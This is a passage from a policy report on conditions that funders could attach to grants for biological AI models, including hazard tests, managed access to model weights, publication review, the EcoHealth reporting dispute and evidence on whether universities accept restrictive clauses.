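| Fixed amount subawards | Recipients could no longer issue them | The laboratory could not use one to pay outside testers an agreed price |

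The law firm Akin says a suspension can last at most 90 days. That would be long enough for the panel to deal with an early warning, but a stop-work order would need a separate ban on sharing the weights.

On July 13, leading universities and research groups urged the administration to withdraw its proposed rule on federal grants. Singh (2026), in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*, cites the American Hospital Association's view that the rule would eliminate existing appeals. Losing that protection would conflict with a hazard gate under which the laboratory can appeal, unless the award provided its own appeal process.

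The proposal is not in force. A stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 stops OMB from finalizing it, or a substantially similar rule, through December 11. The law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

OMB has kept working on the rule. Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026) reports that OMB scheduled consultations with tribal governments for November 9 and 10, before taking final action. *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026), an appeal from the American Institute of Biological Sciences, reports that the National Science Foundation removed the provisions in its draft guidance that rested solely on OMB's proposal, but that other agencies are writing parts of the proposal into their own policies. The institute wants Congress to extend the block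 and make clear that it covers agencies as well as OMB.

It was unclear at the start of December what would happen after December 11. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on December 3 that OMB had asked for another stopgap lasting until March 31. Democrats will control Congress from January, and Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) notes that Rosa DeLauro, in line to lead the House Appropriations Committee, insists that any final spending deal block the rule. A funder writing an award now should use the existing rules and put any power it needs into the award.

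### EcoHealth Alliance and the limit on virus growth

The best-known test of a stop-and-report condition in biology involved EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York. NIH gave it nearly $8 million between May 2014 and July 2021 (The Intercept, 2023), and EcoHealth used some of the money to support coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The award later became part of the argument over the origin of COVID-19, but the dispute about its reporting term is separate.

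The Wuhan researchers planned to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. In 2016 NIH and EcoHealth agreed that if a combined virus grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop experiments with that virus and send NIH the data. Correspondence that later became public shows that EcoHealth itself had suggested this limit.

The researchers then infected mice carrying the human version of a protein that these viruses use to enter cells. Early in the infection, some mice given the combined viruses had far more viral genetic material in their lungs than mice given the parent strain. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, a senior NIH official, told Congress that mice infected with one of the combined viruses had also become sicker, and that EcoHealth had failed to report the finding immediately as its award required.

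| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2018 | EcoHealth submits its fourth-year report, which it says already contained the relevant data |
| July 2019 | EcoHealth starts its fifth-year report on NIH's website, and NIH renews the award |
| September 2019 | The fifth-year report is due |
| April 2020 | NIH terminates the award, then later reinstates and suspends it |
| August 2021 | NIH receives the fifth-year report |
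| January 2023 | The inspector general publishes an audit |
| May 2024 | The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspends EcoHealth from federal funding |
| January 2025 | HHS debars EcoHealth for five years |

The HHS Office of Inspector General's 2023 audit, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*, blamed both organizations. NIH had decided that the work did not need outside review as research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, because it did not reasonably expect the work to create one. It had added the special term on virus growth but given EcoHealth only limited guidance on how to comply. When the fifth-year report did not arrive, NIH waited nearly two years before following up. NIH could not conclude that virus growth had met the benchmark until it had that report.

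The auditors also found that NIH had improperly terminated a grant and that EcoHealth could not obtain scientific records from the Wuhan institute. They found that EcoHealth should not have charged $89,171 in costs, about 3.5 percent of the $2.6 million in transactions they reviewed. EcoHealth said it had reimbursed NIH. This small repayment was for costs such as salaries, bonuses, tuition and travel, and was not a penalty for the late report.

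EcoHealth disputed the two central findings. It said it had tried to submit the fifth-year report on time but NIH's system had locked it out, and that the experiment did not show enhanced growth. In an October 2021 letter to NIH, it argued that the researchers had measured copies of viral genetic material, not the amount of infectious virus, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. The auditors replied that they had no evidence of a complete upload in 2019. They did not judge the science, but noted that NIH's evaluation had found EcoHealth should have reported the research immediately. EcoHealth also rejected HHS's later case for debarment and said it would contest it.

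The condition worked badly on either account. Either EcoHealth exceeded the limit without reporting it, as NIH says, or NIH had the data in April 2018, as EcoHealth says, and nobody there raised a concern. The wording made this dispute possible because it set a tenfold limit without specifying what to measure, in which animals or cells, or how long after infection.

The antibody grant could easily repeat the mistake by requiring the laboratory to report "unexpected capabilities." A better term would require the laboratory to tell a named official within three working days if any internal test on unfamiliar viruses gives a rank correlation of 0.5 or more. The official would have ten days to acknowledge the report in writing, so that nobody could later dispute whether it arrived. A missing progress report should automatically stop the next payment, and the funder should never renew an award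 while a progress report is overdue.

### How much compliance the award needs

The earlier calculation, which valued the conditional award at 36.9 units, assumed that every model that failed its test stayed under managed access. Suppose instead that only a share q of these models stay restricted and the rest become public through release by the laboratory, a leak by an employee or theft.

Of all the models funded, 4 percent are hazardous and fail the test, and 9.5 percent are harmless and fail it. If a hazardous model gets out, its value falls from 40 to −2,900, a loss of 2,940. If a harmless one gets out, its value rises from 40 to 100, because more people can use it. If every failed model became public, the net loss would be

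(0.04 × 2,940) − (0.095 × 60) = 111.9

The award is therefore worth 36.9 − 111.9(1 − q). It is better than refusing the grant only if q is above about 0.67, which means that more than about two-thirds of the models that fail have to stay private.

Managed access from the start needs compliance too, and this matters more because it restricts every model. It is worth 20 − 90(1 − q) if the same share stays restricted:

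| Share that stay restricted (q) | Conditional award | Managed access from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 25.7 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −19 | −25 |
| 0 | −75 | −70 |

Managed access from the start scores lower than refusal when q is under about 0.78. A stricter rule is not necessarily safer for a funder that doubts it can enforce restrictions. The comparison may be unfair to managed access, though, because people might be more eager to obtain a model they know failed a hazard test.

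Enforcement looks like a good investment on these numbers. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 11.2 units to the conditional award, more than twice the cost of the hazard evaluation.

Restrictions become less effective over time as models leak. If each restricted model has a 5 percent chance of leaking every year, 77 percent will still be private after five years but only 66 percent after eight, which is just below the break-even point. With a 1 percent annual chance, 92 percent would still be private after eight years. A late leak may do less harm than an early one, because other groups may have published similar models by then, so the real break-even point probably comes later.

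### Staff, co-funders and copies after the grant

The award binds the university that signed it. It may not bind a postdoctoral researcher who never signed anything, and it will not bind that person's next employer. The university therefore needs a written promise from each person before giving them the model weights, and it should end their access on the day they leave. If the lead researcher wants to take the project to another university, the funder should approve the transfer only after that university accepts the same duties.

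A second funder can weaken the conditions without meaning to. If another foundation pays for the final training run and requires open release, the laboratory could say that the first award does not cover this model, or that it cannot satisfy both funders. The conditions should continue to apply to the data, code and weights produced under the award, regardless of who pays for the next step. Federal policy helps a little, because key personnel on federally funded life sciences projects must disclose their support from other sources.

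Co-funding also makes termination riskier. If the first funder withdraws because of a bad test result and its conditions end with the award, the laboratory can finish the project with the other funder's money, under no hazard clause.

Copies of the model weights are harder to control than people. Testers, backup systems and cloud services may all hold them, and nobody can prove that a deleted file has no duplicate. A register of authorized copies would at least show who should have one. If the weights appear online, the university can ask the website to remove them, which may limit downloads.

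Retraining creates a gap in enforcement that is easy to miss. In the second year after the award, the laboratory might train its restricted model further on new measurements and treat the result as a separate model. It might also train a new model on the restricted model's predictions, without copying its weights. Either model could have the ability that made the panel restrict the original, and the testers' contract would have expired by then.

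These duties could apply if the panel keeps the antibody model private:

> (1) The University must follow this clause for five years after the award ends, even if either side ends the award early. (2) The clause covers the weights, every copy, and any model the University makes by training them further, combining them with other weights or training on their predictions. (3) The University must keep a register of copies and obtain a signed promise from each person before giving them access. (4) The University must not accept other funding for a covered model on terms that conflict with this clause. (5) Each year, a named official must certify that the University has complied. The Funder must then pay $60,000 of the money it held back. (6) The University must report any loss or unauthorized release within 24 hours. (7) The University must not share a new covered model until the Testers and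 the Panel have examined it. The Funder must set aside $100,000 for the examination.

A federal agency would need authority to restrict publishing, as it would during the award. The funder also has to keep the panel and testers available for five years, or specify how to replace them. Otherwise, a harmless new model could stay private under the seventh paragraph because nobody was left to examine it.

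## Would grantees accept these terms?

The laboratory may turn down the antibody grant even if the funder drafts every clause well. The lead researcher decides whether to apply, and the university's contracts office decides whether to sign. Collaborators and co-funders can also block the award, since it would restrict data, code and weights that they helped to produce or pay for.

Each party has its own reasons to object. The researcher worries about credit, students and lost time. The contracts office has to apply university policy and export rules, and it knows later sponsors will ask for any exception it makes now. A partner university may have to accept terms it did not help negotiate, and a co-funder may have an open-data rule that the award contradicts.

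### Milestones, tests and release plans

Grantees are likely to object least to technical milestones, because biologists already apply for NIH awards that they can lose if they miss a milestone. But a contracts office will probably treat a hazard milestone as a publication restriction.

Some developers already test their models for hazards. At the National Academies workshop, Nick Sofroniew said that his company, EvolutionaryScale, first tests a model on a set list of tasks, including some that involve viral proteins. Outside experts then judge whether the model makes harm more likely and whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. This process resembles the test and panel in the antibody grant, except that the company keeps the final decision.

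In March 2024, more than 90 scientists also signed voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design, including a promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The signers showed goodwill, but they did not give any funder the power to hold back a model.

Current practice is less encouraging. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The other developers would not necessarily refuse a test, since many of the tools may be harmless and a funder may never have offered to pay for one. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025), which draws on 130 expert interviews, describes dual-use risks as often overlooked. A funder can correct that more easily than it could overcome opposition to testing.

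Researchers already make brief statements about safety. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) includes a checklist question about safeguards for risky models, which the researchers answered "N/A" because they were not releasing a new pretrained model. A team can judge its own work and write an answer like this in minutes, whereas an outside test takes weeks and the team cannot control the result.

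Release plans will probably meet more resistance than tests, because they restrict access to the model for years. Simone Bianco of Altos Labs, reporting for a discussion group at the National Academies workshop, said limits on access go against computer science's culture of openness and may meet resistance. Anthony Gitter wanted openness by default, with controlled access only for very specific needs.

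Opinion in the field is divided, however. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan asked whether total openness should still be the default, now that dangerous work is cheaper and more people can do it. *Position*, a paper for a workshop on generative AI in health, argues that release should be restricted because only a small community legitimately needs these specialized models.

Some companies have already made their models less useful or less available for the sake of safety. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for ESM3, which made the model worse at tasks such as predicting viral fitness. Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model less useful to vaccine developers, and said the company would keep weighing whether to include such sequences in future models. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, its protein design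 tool.

A university laboratory is less able to make these choices. A company can earn money from a model it keeps private, whereas academics depend on other people using and citing their work. The antibody laboratory also cannot leave out viral data, because it studies viral proteins.

Several groups have consulted developers. Rosetta Commons (2025), a network of more than 100 laboratories that has been home to RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, held discussions at two of its conferences and ran a survey before replying to a US government request for comments. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) drew on interviews with developers to identify safeguards they could build into models and ways to manage access. So developers are willing to discuss safeguards, but discussing safeguards is much easier than signing an award that imposes them. There does not appear to be a published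 study of which of the four award terms developers would accept.

### The surveys of "troublesome clauses"

Grantees will probably find publication approval the hardest term to accept, and it is also the term with the most evidence. COGR and the Association of American Universities (AAU) twice asked the same 20 research universities to report federal award terms that restricted publication, foreign researchers or access to results. The first report, the AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, covers roughly six months from August 2003. The second, COGR and AAU's *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008), covers the second half of 2007.

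| Outcome | 2003–04, all clauses | 2007, all clauses | 2007, publication clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as written | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Accepted after negotiation | 60 | 84 | 45 |
| Award refused | 15 | 16 | 7 |
| Still undecided | 23 | 42 | 19 |
| Total | 138 | 180 | 91 |

Universities usually bargained. In both surveys, they refused the award in about one in eight of the cases that had ended. The figures don't show how often a university removed a restriction entirely, because some negotiated wording still limited what researchers could do.

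In 2007 the Defense Department clause that requires approval before any release of information appeared 44 times, and universities accepted it as written 11 times. All 11 acceptances came from three universities with secure facilities and policies that allowed such restrictions. A funder could therefore find a university willing to sign, but that university might not have the best antibody laboratory.

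All but one of the universities in the first survey had a formal policy against accepting publication restrictions. Some made exceptions when they judged that students would not be harmed and the research was worth doing.

Negotiation was slow even when it succeeded. Of the 74 cases whose length the task force recorded, 55 lasted more than a month. Negotiations averaged 67 days in 2007. One university spent seven months agreeing on new publication wording, then learned that the Defense Department would not allow foreign nationals on the project. The delays often hurt students, because universities could not hire them for the project or because their theses ran late.

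Vague wording also caused trouble, because universities read similar clauses differently. One university received a State Department grant with a confidentiality clause almost identical to the one Stanford had successfully challenged in court in 1991, and it negotiated a change.

These surveys are nearly 20 years old, and COGR's *Guidance and White Papers* lists no later one. Almost two-thirds of the clauses in the 2007 survey came with Defense Department money, often through a company that had passed its own restrictions down to a university. The Defense Department has since changed the most troublesome clause to allow an exemption for fundamental research. Neither survey counted awards that foundations funded with their own money, and the reports do not discuss model weights. The numbers are better evidence of how contracts offices behave than of how often they would refuse the antibody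 grant.

### A delay is easier to accept than a veto

Universities have long accepted short delays to publication. In the *Survey on Federally Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education* by GAO, Congress's audit agency, 91.9 percent of the 160 institutions that answered said they let sponsors delay publication to review a manuscript for intellectual property. Some universities in the first COGR and AAU survey accepted a 30-day period for review and comment in place of the Defense Department clause.

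Stanford's policy permits a delay only if the researcher can publish without restrictions afterward. The antibody panel could keep the weights private indefinitely, which would violate a policy like Stanford's if that policy covers weights. A university might decide that its policy covers papers but not model files, so the funder should find out before making the award.

Some universities elsewhere sign much stricter terms. *The Fine Print of Collaboration* examines the contracts of 484 university–industry projects funded by the Research Council of Norway. In the most common type, the university kept ownership of its intellectual property while the company held the right to exploit it and restricted disclosure. These restrictions protect commercial interests, and universities may be less willing to accept restrictions based on a disputed risk.

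A grantee's acceptance of a term also doesn't prove that the term is harmless. *Suppression clauses in university health research* (Kypri, 2015) describes a 2006 survey of Australian public health academics. Of the 302 who responded, 21 percent said that in the previous five and a half years a funder had used a contract clause to tone down, delay or forbid publication of their findings. The response rate was only 46 percent, and academics with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even so, researchers have good reason to distrust a funder that promises to use its veto only for safety.

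A few researchers refuse outright. The University Post, a University of Copenhagen newspaper, reports that in 2008 Heine Andersen would not sign a Danish government contract that gave an agency the publishing rights to his results and bound him to complete confidentiality.

### What professors would trade for a grant

Even if the contracts office is willing to sign, the researcher has to want the award. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at about 150 major US institutions how they valued different grants. They emailed 131,672 people between October 2022 and March 2023 and analyzed answers from 4,175 professors who did research.

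One experiment offered each professor a hypothetical grant of random size ($100,000 to $2 million) and length (two to ten years). The professors then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make in their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on those without tenure. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30 percent moved the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

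In the other experiment, each professor saw a shorter grant with a stated amount and a longer one without. They then named the amount that would make the longer grant just as attractive. Myers and Tham modelled a grant's value as proportional to

A^γ × D^(1−γ)

where A is the amount, D is the duration and γ is the weight that professors place on money. They estimated γ at about 0.8, so a 1 percent increase in money was worth nearly four times as much as a 1 percent increase in time. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year.

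The experiments don't show that a funder could get researchers to accept a hazard clause by adding money, because the hypothetical grants carried no publication limits, safety reviews or conditions on later funding. The professors also came from every field, and presumably few of them had built biological models. Only about 3 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, though respondents resembled nonrespondents on most measures that the researchers could check.

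The method would work well for the missing question. A researcher could offer biological model developers a $1 million grant with no restrictions, then ask how large a grant with a hazard gate would have to be to seem equally attractive. Repeating this for each of the four terms would show how much more money developers would need to accept it. Some might say no amount would be enough, which would be just as useful to know.

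Myers and Tham concluded that grant design affects which researchers seek a grant more than it affects what they do once they have one. If hazard conditions work the same way, they could mainly affect who applies.

### Would strict terms send dangerous projects elsewhere?

Critics of conditions can argue that the riskiest projects will find other money. That would require another funder willing to pay and ask for less in return. The team would also have to suspect, before building the model, that it would fail the test. Even then, the objection matters only if the move leads to a worse outcome, such as the release of weights that the original funder would have kept private.

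The second requirement is quite plausible for the antibody grant. A team with an unusually good method would expect to score high on unfamiliar viruses, so it would have the most to lose from a limit of 0.6, while a mediocre team could sign without worrying.

The invented figures from the earlier calculation give a sense of how much this matters. They valued the conditional award at 36.9 units and outright funding with open release at −70. Suppose that every harmless project stays, but a share y of the hazardous ones move to a funder that lets them publish openly. Each hazardous project is worth −573 units under the conditional award and −2,920 under open release, counting the harm to everyone no matter who paid. Because 5 percent of projects are hazardous, the value of offering the conditional award becomes

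36.9 − 117y

Conditions would be worse than no conditions only if more than about 91 percent of the hazardous projects left. Below that, the original funder still catches some models that would otherwise have been released openly. The possibility that projects will leave is therefore a weak reason to drop conditions altogether.

The risk that grantees will refuse the terms is a good reason not to make them too strict. Suppose a longer, more intrusive evaluation caught 90 percent of hazardous models instead of 80 percent. That would add 14.7 units, but the gain would disappear if the extra burden drove away 11 percent of the hazardous projects.

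The evidence on whether teams would leave is indirect. Money is scarce for most teams. Myers and Tham cite success rates of 10 to 20 percent at major funding agencies, and the professors in their survey expected to raise about $549,000 each over five years, on top of roughly $431,000 already guaranteed. The average professor would not lightly give up $3 million. Leading groups have more choices, though, and they are the most likely to build a highly capable model.

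*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses NIH data to show that it takes substantial funding to make scientists change direction even slightly. This suggests that a team that dislikes a hazard clause would look for another sponsor for the same project rather than switch to a safer topic. But the team can accept the clause without changing its topic, so accepting may still be easier than finding another sponsor.

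People at the National Academies workshop took evasion seriously. Imperiale worried that researchers facing a restrictive journal would try others until one agreed to publish. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which builds and funds biological models, noted that computational work is easier to move to another country than laboratory work. Both offered informed opinions, but neither counted projects that had changed funders. A funder could start collecting better evidence by asking applicants who decline an award why, and checking a year later whether they had found other money.

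### What might persuade a laboratory to sign

Researchers have serious objections to these terms. A laboratory that cannot post its model's weights loses users and citations, and outsiders can no longer inspect the whole model for mistakes. Restrictions can also force foreign students off a project. These losses may achieve nothing, since about seven in ten of the models that failed the test in the earlier calculation were harmless. A researcher who accepts that some models are dangerous could still reasonably refuse the terms.

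Narrow coverage would probably help most, because it spares most researchers any burden. Participants at the workshop broadly agreed that most computational biology raises little concern, and one said that "the strongest mitigation strategies should be limited to the most serious threats." A funder that puts the full hazard clause in every award will have trouble convincing researchers that it plans to use the clause sparingly. For the few awards that need the clause, restricting only the weights and bulk predictions, and not publication of the paper, would protect most of what students need for their theses.

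Paying for the evaluation removes a practical objection. NTI's Jaime Yassif told the workshop that academics and small startups lack the resources to build managed access, and that government funders have an important role in supporting it. Carter and Butchello also want funders to pay for new platforms where none exist. But paying for platforms doesn't compensate researchers for lost recognition. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a data repository, suggested letting researchers formally register their risk analyses so they could list the analyses on a résumé. This would cost the funder very little, but promotion committees would have to value the analyses for it to work.

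Fixed criteria matter because universities object to new demands made partway through a project. COGR and AAU describe a university that had worked for a year on a DARPA-funded project when the company in charge announced that every publication must carry an export-control warning. That university and another on the project protested because neither had agreed to this. Researchers may want firmer guarantees now that a proposed rewrite of the federal grant rules would make it easier for agencies to end awards.

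A review with a short deadline resembles the delays that universities already accept. The AAU/COGR Task Force advised that any review before publication should have a precise time limit and a narrow scope. The antibody panel has 30 days and a numerical standard, which fits that advice fairly well. But the deadline does little for a laboratory whose model fails, because the weights could stay private for years. The award could require the panel to review the model again every year and release the weights once similar models are public.

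Independent judges address the fear that a funder will protect itself. They also add expertise. Patangay, speaking partly as a funder, thought funders are less able to analyze a project's risks than the researchers who know it best. The panel's antibody specialist can supply some of that knowledge without researchers' usual optimism about their own work.

Independent review matters even for mild terms. Many universities told COGR and AAU that they dislike clauses that let an agency object to a publication but not block it, because they may feel they have to comply to protect their future funding. The funder's 30-day right to object in the antibody grant could have the same effect. Sending the objection to the panel helps because the laboratory can argue its case without openly defying its sponsor.

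The right to appeal should reassure researchers that one bad test will not be final, but it is unclear how much this would affect their willingness to sign. An appeal would be of little use if the team dispersed before it was decided.

The funder should publish the full clause with its call for proposals. Contracts offices could then object before researchers have planned around the money, and the funder would learn which paragraphs cause the most trouble while it can still change them.
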